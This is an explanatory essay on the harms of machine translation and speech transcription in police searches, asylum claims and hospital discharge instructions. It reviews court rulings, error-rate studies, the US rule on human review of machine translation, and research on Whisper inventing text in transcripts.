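In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld a state trooper's search of a car in Kentucky. The trooper typed short, direct questions into Google Translate and showed the driver the Spanish, and the driver answered in English. When the trooper asked to search the car, the driver nodded. The trial court had believed the trooper's account of a long conversation without confusion, and the appeals court could reverse that finding only for clear error. The defence had no evidence that the app had mistranslated anything during the stop.

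The results in other cases also depended on what surrounded the translation:

- In Texas in 2017, an officer looked up "Puedo buscar?" on Google Translate. He had already asked in English and pointed, and the driver had opened the trunk. Murguia considered the facts nearly identical to his own case except for this.
- In Georgia in 2020, a judge accepted consent that an officer had obtained through an app, partly because a certified translation of the conversation indicated that the driver had agreed.
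- The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020) upheld the search of a bus passenger's suitcase. The officer had called it a "bolsa", a bag, but the court thought the context and the passenger's response made up for the imperfect Spanish.

Some discussions group Leiva's case with these, but an app played only a minor part in it. The trooper used one to translate "You are free to go", but he did not get "Puedo buscar su coche?" from it. Bauer still upheld the search. Leiva had agreed at once, and his car was about 20 feet away, so he could hardly have thought that the trooper wanted help finding it. The same could be said of Cruz-Zamora, but unlike Leiva, he kept saying he did not understand.

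Judges mostly looked for signs of confusion, which is reasonable when nobody has kept the translation, but those signs reveal only some misunderstandings. The Kentucky trooper testified that when Spanish speakers didn't understand the app, their confusion was obvious. He had no way of noticing those who confidently misunderstood it, because a fluent translation can mislead people without confusing them. A nod is also weak evidence of understanding, because people nod at police officers for other reasons.

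*United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania in 2021, the same year as Dubow's opinion, shows how hard it is for a court to judge a translation it cannot read. During a stop, a police corporal used Google Translate, which produced the statement that the driver's boyfriend "is a trailer", when in fact he drove one. The corporal then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app translated "search" as *registrar*, the verb that Leiva's experts had recommended. But prosecutors called nobody to testify that *registrar* means "to search", and Judge Matthew Brann refused to assume it. He noted that other courts had accepted *buscar*, although it is the less accurate verb.

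Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where the defence submitted screenshots in which the app turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register", and Griffin treated them as examples of mistranslation. The word was presumably *registrar*, which has both meanings. If so, the app had translated correctly and everyone in the courtroom misread the result. Back-translation can also choose the wrong meaning. It would have usefully warned Wolting by returning "Can I find the car", but it could also return "Can I register the car" and make an officer distrust a correct translation.

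Brann found no valid consent, partly because the app seemed to have turned the corporal's request into a statement, though his original English was barely phrased as a question. Brann called Google Translate a useful tool with "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error". He still admitted the evidence because the driver's false identification and other suspicious details gave the corporal probable cause.

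These rulings are a skewed sample, because drivers ask a court to suppress evidence only if the police found some. A driver who misread the screen, and whose car was searched without anything being found, would not appear in any of them.

### Errors in asylum files

Asylum seekers in the United States may have to tell their story both in writing and in interviews, and officials can hold differences between the versions against them. A mistranslation can create a difference where there was none. A judge who sees only the English translation may not realise that software produced it.

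Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports that a US court denied a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee's claim because her written application did not match her other account. According to the part of the article reprinted by The Living Library, she had said in interviews that she went through one event alone, but the written statement seemed to place other people with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the documents in 2020, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". It isn't clear who had used the tool. Of the published cases, this one has the best evidence that a translation error affected the outcome, because the judge reportedly rejected the claim over the discrepancy the error had created. That evidence comes from one translator's reading of the file.

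Carlos, a Brazilian identified by a pseudonym, cannot read and spent six months in immigration detention in California. Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports that he filled out his asylum papers himself with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. The papers that reached the court named the wrong city and state, and some sentences came out reversed. His translator, Samara Zuza, thinks these errors explain why the authorities rejected his first attempts to get out of detention. They released him in May 2020, after he had started working with her, which fits her explanation, but they may have had other reasons for the rejections and the release.

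Futurism, citing an article in the Guardian, describes an asylum applicant who was fleeing an abusive father. She called him "mi jefe", colloquial Spanish for "my father", but the translation app rendered it literally as "my boss". Her claim was among those that failed over such discrepancies. The source for the link between the error and the refusal is Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a network of volunteer and professional translators. Koren also told Context about a different kind of failure, in which lawyers missed a crucial detail of a woman's domestic abuse because the app they had chosen kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

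All four cases come through Koren's organisation. It knows the files, and Koren used to work for Google Translate, but it also campaigns for human translators and sees the cases that have gone wrong. The same caution applies to Koren's statement to Context that one of the group's translators estimated machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases. This is one person's estimate about his own caseload, and a "problem" need not be a refusal. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* is more careful and attributes "at least one" rejected Afghan claim in the past year to such errors.

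Nobody has published a figure for how often translation apps are used in asylum files, but governments sometimes push people towards them. To reduce a backlog that stood at 117,000 applications in 2023, the British Home Office replaced some interviews with a questionnaire that claimants had to answer in English within 20 working days. People without a lawyer or an English-speaking friend had few options other than an app. Context also cites a 2019 investigation which found that US officials were instructed to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media, much as the Israeli police had used machine translation to read the construction worker's post.

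### What public-service workers report

Court rulings and news stories overrepresent cases where something went wrong. To study ordinary use, a British research project surveyed 2,520 people who work in public services such as health care, social work, policing and law. About a third (828) had used machine translation at work. Police officers described using it to take accounts from victims and to tell people that they were under arrest. A solicitor used it on documents to build up evidence. Social workers used it in safeguarding, which means protecting people from abuse and other harm. Twenty-one respondents brought up consent, although no question mentioned it.

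The researcher also interviewed social workers. Some hesitated at first to discuss using machine translation because it might look improper, and many had never received advice on it from their managers. A few seemed to think it must be acceptable because somebody was researching it. Others avoided it because a court might later examine what they had told a family. Some doubted the human interpreter and used an app as a second opinion, which is risky because the interpreter is probably more reliable.

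Respondents were mostly pleased with the software, and none described a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because most did not speak the languages they were translating into and could judge only whether the conversation had seemed to go well. Wolting had likewise found Cruz-Zamora's answers "appropriate". In an earlier study by the same researcher, a mental health advocate had used Google Translate to give patients detained in hospital information about their rights. An interpreter later told the advocate that the translation was almost unintelligible. In late 2024, the researcher tested the British legal phrase "to section you", meaning to detain you in hospital, and Google Translate rendered it in Portuguese as "to dry you".

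The survey also cannot show how common machine translation is across British public services, because respondents chose to take part. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, while people who feared criticism may have stayed away or denied using machine translation. The true share could be lower or higher than a third. The count of 21 is best read as a minimum, since people who used an app to explain a procedure or a search may have obtained consent without calling it that.

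### When a bad translation is better than none

The project sorts uses of machine translation on a grid of stakes against reliance. Filled in with examples like those above, it looks like this:

| | Little reliance on the software | Heavy reliance on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | An officer with some Spanish looks up a word while giving directions | An officer with no Spanish asks a driver where he is going |
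| High stakes | A bilingual colleague checks a translated letter about a child's care | An officer with no Spanish asks for consent to a search |

The bottom right corner is the dangerous one. The lines between the boxes are deliberately loose because a conversation can cross them without warning. Wolting's moved from an uncle in Kansas City to cash and then to a search, using the same laptop and method even as the stakes rose.

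Even in those situations, an app may be the only way to communicate. A social worker who follows up an anonymous tip may find a frightened family whose language she did not expect, and a child may be at risk if she leaves to book an interpreter. Interpreters also do not always do better than apps. The British project found that poor interpreting was a prominent reason why people turned to software. At Leiva's trial, a court interpreter from Guatemala had trouble with his Cuban Spanish. Carlos had been unable to talk even to other detainees for months, and without the app he might have had no asylum application. The researcher's test, which seems right, is whether not using the software is riskier than using it.

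Consent searches do badly on this test. If a trooper cannot ask the question properly, he does not search the car unless he has other legal grounds, and the driver loses nothing. The wording also hardly changes between stops, so a police force can pay for a good translation once and use it for years. Each asylum statement is different and needs translating, but there is usually time for someone to check the translation first.

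### Who could have caught the errors

The police were best placed to prevent misreadings in the searches. Brann described a properly translated form, which the driver reads and signs, as the "gold standard" where no interpreter is available. Forms need checking too, and he cited a 2002 case in which a judge found no consent because mistakes had made the form nonsensical. Pennsylvania's police had prepared forms but had not made sure that troopers used them. Kansas's highway patrol had no policy against using Google Translate and had evidently failed to tell Wolting that he could call an interpreter. A rule requiring officers to save the text of each translation would have helped every court in these cases, including those that sided with the police.

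Google's share of the responsibility is smaller. But as with Facebook's translator, the officers were hardly misusing the product, and by 2018 published rulings had made this use easy to foresee. No judge had to decide whether Google had tested for it or warned about it, since these were criminal cases and Google was not a party. The app could ask users which meaning they intend when a short sentence has two, which could have made a difference in Kansas. This would be as useful to tourists as to police officers, so Google would not need to build a special version or predict who was typing.

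For asylum files, the answer depends more on who used the tool. Carlos could not have caught the mistakes himself. He cannot read, so a back-translation on the screen would not have helped him, though one read aloud might have. The authorities who detained him could have found him an interpreter. In the Afghan woman's case, if the file had included the Pashto original and a note that software had produced the English, the judge would have had a reason to have the pronouns checked before treating them as a contradiction.

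The builders' replies to Context do not address this. Google said that it tests each of its 133 languages to a high standard and pointed out that the service is free. That assurance encourages people to rely on the service, and many use it because they cannot afford an alternative. OpenAI declined to comment but pointed to its rules against using its models for high-risk government decisions, including asylum decisions. Those rules might stop an official from using ChatGPT to decide a claim, but they do little for an applicant who uses it to translate her own statement.

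Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* tests language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, and notes that asylum seekers depend on such tools for hundreds of documents because funding is lacking. A builder that advertises Pashto support could run similar tests before release, using first-person accounts like those asylum seekers write, and publish how often its tool translates "I" as "we".

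## Machine-translated instructions for hospital patients

Patients leaving an American emergency department are given a sheet of discharge instructions listing their diagnosis, medicines, follow-up appointments and the symptoms for which they should return. If a patient does not read English, the doctor may run the sheet through a translation app. Nobody has good figures for how often such apps distort a police officer's question or an asylum seeker's statement, but several studies have counted the errors in translated discharge sheets and asked clinicians or professional translators how much harm those errors could do.

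Doctors often turn to an app because they have no other way to get a written translation. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021) explains that most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but often can't order a written translation for a patient who is about to leave. Their record systems contain ready-made sheets on common diagnoses in many languages, but these don't include instructions specific to one patient, such as to come to the eye clinic at eight on Thursday with records from another hospital.

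Before an experiment reported in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 doctors. About once a month, 17% used Google Translate for discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often. The doctors were volunteers, and nearly half saw patients who spoke little English every day, so the share of all American doctors who use it this way is probably lower.

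### Google Translate in 2019

In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues published a study in JAMA Internal Medicine of 647 sentences from emergency discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Spanish and Chinese. According to Mehandru and colleagues' summary, most of the translations were accurate, but 2% of the Spanish sentences (about 13) and 8% of the Chinese ones (about 52) could have caused clinically significant harm.

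*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a more recent trial, gives the same study's accuracy figures. Google Translate got 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences right. So roughly a quarter of the faulty Spanish sentences were dangerous, compared with about two-fifths of the faulty Chinese ones.

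Another study that Wu and colleagues cite covered more languages and found that Google Translate's accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, about 82% for both Korean and Chinese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. A hospital that was satisfied with the app in Spanish would have learned very little about the quality of the translations its Armenian patients were getting.

The 2019 figures measure potential harm. Reviewers judged what might happen if a patient followed the translation, but nobody tracked patients to see whether they did. The software has also changed since, so these numbers are best taken as a starting point for the newer trials.

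### From one sentence to a whole sheet

A 2% error rate sounds low, but a patient takes home a whole sheet. Suppose each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a harmful error, and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sentence says nothing about the others. The chance that a sheet of *n* sentences contains at least one harmful error is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten sentences, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, at a 2% rate, and 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, at 8%. Many sheets are shorter. The ones that emergency physicians wrote for Wu and colleagues had five to seven sentences, and at six sentences the chances fall to about 11% and 39%.

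The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but unlikely to hold exactly. A doctor who writes in abbreviations usually does so throughout the page. If the software gets a drug's name wrong in one line, it will probably get it wrong in the next. Errors therefore cluster, which changes the result considerably.

If 8% of the sentences in 1,000 ten-sentence sheets are harmful, there are 800 harmful sentences. Scattered at random, they would affect about 566 sheets. If they always came in groups of four on the same sheet, they would affect only 200. The sentence rate alone therefore puts the share of bad sheets anywhere between 8%, if every sentence on a bad sheet is harmful, and 80%, if no sheet has more than one harmful sentence. At a sentence rate of 2%, the range is 2% to 20%, so the 18% from the independence formula is close to the worst case.

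When translation errors cluster, fewer patients get a bad sheet, but those who do get several bad instructions at once. Clustering might also make a bad sheet easier to notice, since four strange sentences are harder to overlook than one.

### Azure against professional translators

A newer trial has results for individual sections and for whole instruction sets, so we can check how far off the independence assumption is. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos et al., 2025) compared Microsoft's Azure translation service with professional translators on 34 sets of paediatric discharge instructions, containing 148 sections, in each of four languages. Professional translators scored both versions on a five-point scale without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they found a "clinically impactful" error.

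| Language | Sections, Azure | Sections, professionals | Whole sets, Azure | Whole sets, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Only one of the 34 Somali sets that Azure translated had no such error. In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals on individual sections. It had errors in twice as many whole sets (eight versus four), but with only 34 sets, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial is also too small to establish that the two are equally safe in Spanish.

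The professionals also did surprisingly poorly, with a clinically impactful error in more than half of their Chinese sets. Either professional translation of these sheets is much worse than hospitals assume, or the scorers were strict about what counts as impactful, and probably both are partly true. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than any single percentage. Azure's Somali sections had a serious error about seven times as often as the professionals' did.

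The sets averaged about 4.35 sections each. If errors in different sections were independent, 26% of Azure's Spanish sets, 90% of its Vietnamese sets and 96% of its Chinese sets would contain at least one error. The observed shares were 24%, 82% and 88%. The professionals' shares were also lower than predicted, at 38% rather than 47% for Vietnamese and 32% rather than 45% for Somali. Mild clustering of errors would produce this pattern, but so would sets of uneven length, and Martos and colleagues note that their comparison does not adjust for length. Assuming independence seems to overstate the danger somewhat, but not wildly. These data cannot show whether errors cluster among the sentences within a section.

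### Trials of language models

Azure's service is a dedicated translator, but a doctor today may well use a general chatbot instead. Most published trials of language models are small, and their results look best in Spanish.

In a 2025 study by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated personalised instructions for children's care into Spanish about as well as professionals did, according to Briva-Iglesias's 2026 research review, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*. A pilot study from January 2026, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet produced clinically acceptable Spanish. The reviewers, who were interpreters, flagged one case because the vocabulary differed between Spanish-speaking regions. The pilot had no human translations for comparison. Its paper gives the sample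 size of a paediatric GPT-4o study, apparently the one by Ray and colleagues, as 20.

A trial of 20 translated instruction sheets cannot rule out rare but dangerous errors. If one sheet in 20 contained a harmful error, the trial would have about a 36% chance of finding none.

The same problem affects the main result in the trial by Wu and colleagues. Emergency physicians wrote four sets of instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The hospital's medical translators, one for each language, scored the output without knowing which tool had produced it. Average scores out of five were close: 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored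 higher than Google Translate.

For both Copilot and Google Translate, the translators found potential harm in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. They found none in ChatGPT-4's output, which is encouraging but rests on only 12 translated sheets. If one in ten of its sheets were harmful, a sample of 12 would still contain no harmful sheets more than a quarter of the time.

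Many of the harmful passages involved abbreviations that the tools mistranslated or left unexplained. Doctors could prevent some of these problems by writing the words out in English before they translate. Discharge notes also contain typing and dictation mistakes, according to the Claude pilot. A translator may turn a garbled English sentence into one that is fluent but wrong.

Results outside Spanish vary so much that it is hard to advise hospitals. The March 2026 review *Beyond translation* reports a study by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 fell to about 89% and Google Translate to about 80%, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. Azure's Chinese result of 88% is far higher than that 6%, but the numbers can't be used to rank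 the products because the two trials used different tools and texts, and probably different thresholds for harm.

The findings for Vietnamese are just as inconsistent, and a hospital could find a paper to support either conclusion. Azure made impactful errors in 82% of Vietnamese sets, while Wu and colleagues found no harmful Vietnamese output from any of the three tools they tested. They also cite a study that found ChatGPT's Vietnamese error rate unacceptably high in instructions for boys recovering from circumcision.

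Two patterns recur across the trials. Software does best in Spanish and worse in languages with less text online. A 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, which Briva-Iglesias summarises, found the second pattern again across Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish.

These trials also go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues tested the versions publicly available in September 2024, and their results appeared 19 months later. Current models are probably better, perhaps much better, but a hospital needs figures for the model it uses and the languages its patients read.

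### Can a doctor spot a bad translation?

The doctor who hands a patient translated instructions is the last person who could stop a bad translation, but usually cannot read it. Mehandru and colleagues tested whether two kinds of help make up for doctors not being able to read the translation.

One was back-translation, in which Google Translate turned its own Chinese output back into English. The other was an automatic quality score. A quality-estimation program compares the original with the translation and predicts how a human judge would rate the result, without needing a correct translation to compare it with. The program in this experiment, COMET-QE, gives a score between −1 and 1. Raw scores mean little to a doctor, so the researchers converted them into three labels:

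- above 0.101, the translation is consistent with the source;
- from 0.072 to 0.101, it retains most of the meaning;
- below 0.072, it preserves only some of the meaning and misses significant parts.

These cut-offs are based on one bilingual doctor's ratings of 125 other sentences. The middle band is very narrow, so a small change in the score could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

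The researchers tested 28 sentences from six real discharge notes. They deliberately picked complicated sentences and words with several meanings, so the error rate was far higher than in ordinary use. Three bilingual doctors judged 13 of the 28 Chinese translations inadequate. They rated nine as posing at least a moderate clinical risk, including one as life-threatening. That translation turned "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures" into something like "seizure of seizure". It also made "bridge" part of a drug's name, when the English recommended a week of clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning temporary cover.

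None of the 65 doctors who took part knew Chinese. Each first decided, without help, whether to give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then went through the same sentences again, 35 with back-translations and 30 with quality labels. To score them, the researchers used confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

Here *S* is the number of sentences and *c* is the doctor's confidence. The sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A doctor who is wrong loses a whole point if fully confident and a fifth of a point if doubtful.

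Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2% to 19.6% of the maximum. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9% to 8.6%, a difference that could be chance. The results for individual sentences are less favorable to the labels. This table shows the share of doctors who made the right decision.

| What the English said | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
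|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics for seven days, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| This painkiller causes drowsiness, so don't drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
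| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation did better on every one of these. The quality labels scored higher overall because doctors with back-translations were less willing to hand over good translations. Withholding a good translation also does some harm, because the patient may go home with nothing readable. But approving a wrong antibiotic instruction is usually worse, and the two mistakes count equally in the score.

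The quality labels missed dangerous errors because the program rates how well a translation preserves the overall meaning. A translation can keep nearly all of the meaning and still give the wrong dose. Of the nine translations that posed at least moderate risk, two got the best label and five got the middle one, so a doctor would have read that seven of the nine kept all or most of the original meaning.

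Back-translation can hide an error by turning a mistranslation back into good English, which may be why it helped so little with the warning about ibuprofen. It can also add an error, as with *registrar* in the police searches. And it gives a doctor more to read on each sheet, although one reason for using an app was to save time.

The doctors reported limited confidence in using either aid: 2.6 out of 5 for the quality system and 1.6 for Google Translate with back-translations. They preferred the quality system even though it let more of the dangerous errors through, perhaps because a label looks like an expert's judgment, while a garbled back-translation makes the whole system look bad. When asked what they would like instead, they chose a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that matter in medicine.

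The researchers told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations, so they may have approved more than they would at work. The experiment covered one language pair and one translator, and no patient read the instructions. It also didn't test showing both aids together, an obvious next step. Even a doctor who catches every bad sentence needs someone who knows Chinese to rewrite it, and American law already requires hospitals to find such a person.

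### The human-review rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. National origin is one of the protected grounds, and the regulations under the section include duties towards patients with limited English. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote these regulations in May 2024 and added a provision on machine translation. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the rule, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

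- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A sheet with drug doses on it probably meets all three of the rule's criteria. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a note for a law firm's clients, Nguyen (2026) expects many hospital documents to meet at least one. In proposing the rule in 2022, HHS reasoned that all the studies it had reviewed showed error rates too high for use in health settings (quoted in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*). The newer Spanish results make that conclusion harder to apply to every language, but the rule has the same requirements for Spanish and Somali.

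A bilingual nurse or receptionist does not automatically count as a qualified translator. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to hospitals and other health organisations, says that the person must have demonstrated proficiency in writing both languages, and that an employee's own claim of proficiency is not enough. The letter makes an exception for emergencies. For example, an ambulance crew with no other help available may use a translation app while someone looks for an interpreter, as long as a qualified translator checks the output as soon as practicable. An ordinary discharge at two in the morning doesn't resemble that example, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the exception.

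According to the letter, hospitals should warn patients that a translation may contain errors when the text needs no review. Nguyen points out that a few months earlier, HHS had declined to require such a notice and rejected a proposal that a human check every machine translation. The letter explains how HHS interprets the law, but it is not binding.

The review rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulations only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force, and said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin. The online text still contained the translation paragraph on 20 July 2026.

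The law around it has become weaker, however. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bans national-origin discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. In a December 2025 guide, the National Health Law Program (2025) wrote that HHS's Title VI regulations covered unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. In July 2026 HHS removed the coverage of unintentional discrimination, so a practice no longer breaches those regulations merely because it has a worse effect on one group. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, explains that the change is limited to Title VI. The review rule is unaffected, but a patient whose hospital carelessly gives her a bad translation has lost one way to complain.

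The review rule places the duty on the "covered entity", broadly an organisation that receives federal health money or runs a federal health programme, which includes nearly every American hospital. It does not apply to Google, Microsoft or OpenAI as the builder of a translator. This is because Section 1557 regulates how health programmes treat the people they serve, and federal funding gives the government the power to do so. It also makes practical sense to put the duty on the hospital, which knows that the text is a discharge sheet, which language the patient reads, and what would happen if the dose were wrong, while a builder whose app receives six pasted sentences may know none of this.

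A hospital's review protects only its own patients. If a translator in Boston corrects a mistranslated abbreviation, the same software can repeat the mistake in Seattle the next day. The builder could test common medical abbreviations once and correct them for everyone. It could also publish error rates for medical text in each language, so that a hospital would know before buying the service that translations into Somali were far less accurate than those into Spanish. By 2019 anyone who followed the medical journals knew that doctors might use translation software for discharge sheets, so builders can't call the use unforeseeable.

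In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility. Health systems would answer for what they buy, how they train staff and how they oversee clinical use, and vendors would have to be open about their models' limits and intended uses. The state measures that Nguyen describes do not go as far. California requires AI communications to carry a disclaimer if no human has reviewed them, and Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in care. A California bill that was pending in May 2026 would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of "translation".

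### The harm of going without

A reviewed translation is better than an unreviewed one, but without unreviewed translations, many patients would get none at all. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

Going without translation can also harm patients. Those with limited English understand less about their medicines and appointments, make more medication errors and have more unplanned return visits to the emergency department, according to the *Pragmatic Assessment*. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found higher odds of readmission and repeat emergency visits among adults who did not share a language with their clinicians. The differences were smaller where patients had access to verified interpretation. The groups compared may differ in other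 ways, such as income, but the smaller gap with interpretation suggests that language accounts for part of the difference.

The *Pragmatic Assessment* recommends writing the instructions in English and having a certified interpreter read them to the patient. This avoids machine translation errors, but the patient then has to remember what the interpreter said. Mehandru and colleagues cite research that found a conversation with an interpreter was not enough for patients to recall what to do once they were home.

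Whether an unreviewed app translation is better than an English sheet seems to depend heavily on the language. The 8% figure and the Azure trial allow a rough comparison for a hospital with 100 Spanish-speaking patients. If professionals translate for eight of them and the rest get English, about seven patients get a Spanish sheet free of clinically impactful errors and one gets a faulty sheet. If Azure translates for everybody and nobody checks, about 76 get a good sheet and 24 a faulty one. Whether people would accept that trade depends on how bad the typical error is compared with a sheet the patient can't read.

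By the same calculation, professional translators would produce about five good sheets and three faulty ones for 100 Somali-speaking patients. Azure would produce a sheet for every patient, but 97 of the sheets would be faulty and only three good, so fewer patients would have reliable instructions.

The calculation borrows figures from different hospitals and treats every impactful error as equally serious, so it only illustrates how much the choice differs between the two languages. Hospitals need a trial that compares medication errors between patients given a machine translation and patients given an English sheet, but none has been done yet. *Beyond translation* reports that even imperfect AI interpretation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors. Reassurance is poor evidence of safety, because a fluent but wrong instruction also reassures people. Lopez Vera expressly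 leaves aside whether AI is better than no interpretation. She objects that hospitals will come to treat it as an acceptable substitute for qualified staff in routine care, and a hospital that already gives most of these patients nothing in their own language would find that tempting.

A strict review rule can also backfire. The regulation requires language services to be accurate and timely, but a hospital that can't find a translator before the patient leaves may give the patient the instructions in English. That may breach the general duty to provide meaningful access, though it attracts less attention than a bad translation. The patient may then photograph the sheet and translate it at home with the same app, which makes the same errors without a doctor or translator seeing them.

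Post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine's draft, avoids much of this conflict. Briva-Iglesias reports that in the study by Brewster and colleagues, post-editing produced translations as good as or better than those of professionals working alone, and took much less time than translating by hand. It also satisfies the federal rule if the translator is qualified. It probably saves the most time in Spanish, where the draft needs the least correction. A translator who receives a Somali draft with serious errors in nine sections out of ten might finish sooner by starting again from the English.

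## Whisper transcription in hospitals against its maker's warning

Hospitals also use AI scribes, which record a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's file. Some companies built their scribes on Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022 with a recommendation against high-risk uses. Researchers later found that Whisper sometimes wrote sentences nobody had spoken. Emergency doctors got their translation apps directly from the builder, but these scribes came from a second company, which could have either caught Whisper's errors or passed them on to the hospital.

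### A research model with a warning

OpenAI let anyone download Whisper for free. The Decoder reported that the company was releasing it primarily for research. In the model card, OpenAI lists AI researchers as the primary intended users but notes that developers may also find Whisper useful. The company recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges anyone who deploys the model to test it first in their own setting.

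OpenAI also disclosed that transcripts may include words nobody said. Whisper has the same encoder-decoder design as a neural translator but starts from sound instead of text. OpenAI hypothesizes that the model mixes transcribing with guessing the next word from its general knowledge of language. If that is right, the model should rely mostly on guessing when a recording contains little speech.

Tests on clips with no speech support this, since any text in the transcript must be invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips. Neither figure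 is an error rate for ordinary conversation.

### Invented sentences in real speech

The best-known evidence on ordinary speech comes from *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). They used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran each one through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

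Researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 audio segments. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. It also added thanks for watching to the end of transcripts of people retelling Cinderella.

The 187 segments make up 1.4% of the total, but some had invented text in only one of the two runs. Of the 26,280 individual transcripts, 312 (about 1.2%) contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

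Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some described violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or directed the reader to a website. As with the discharge sheets, the harm is potential, because nobody was treated on the basis of these transcripts.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. They suspected that pauses were the cause, because 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group.

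Their own statistical model suggests that pauses are only part of the answer. In that model the difference in silence multiplies the odds of a hallucination by:

e^(0.951 × (0.41 − 0.15)) ≈ 1.28

But longer utterances also raise the odds, and speakers with aphasia used about four fewer words per segment. That multiplies their odds by e^(0.056 × (−4)), or about 0.80, which almost cancels the effect of the pauses, so most of the gap is left to aphasia itself, though this estimate is rather uncertain. Other features of their speech, such as broken-off words, may also cause transcription errors.

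In spring 2023, 312 of the 374 transcripts of the 187 segments contained invented text. By December, OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the segments still produced any, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

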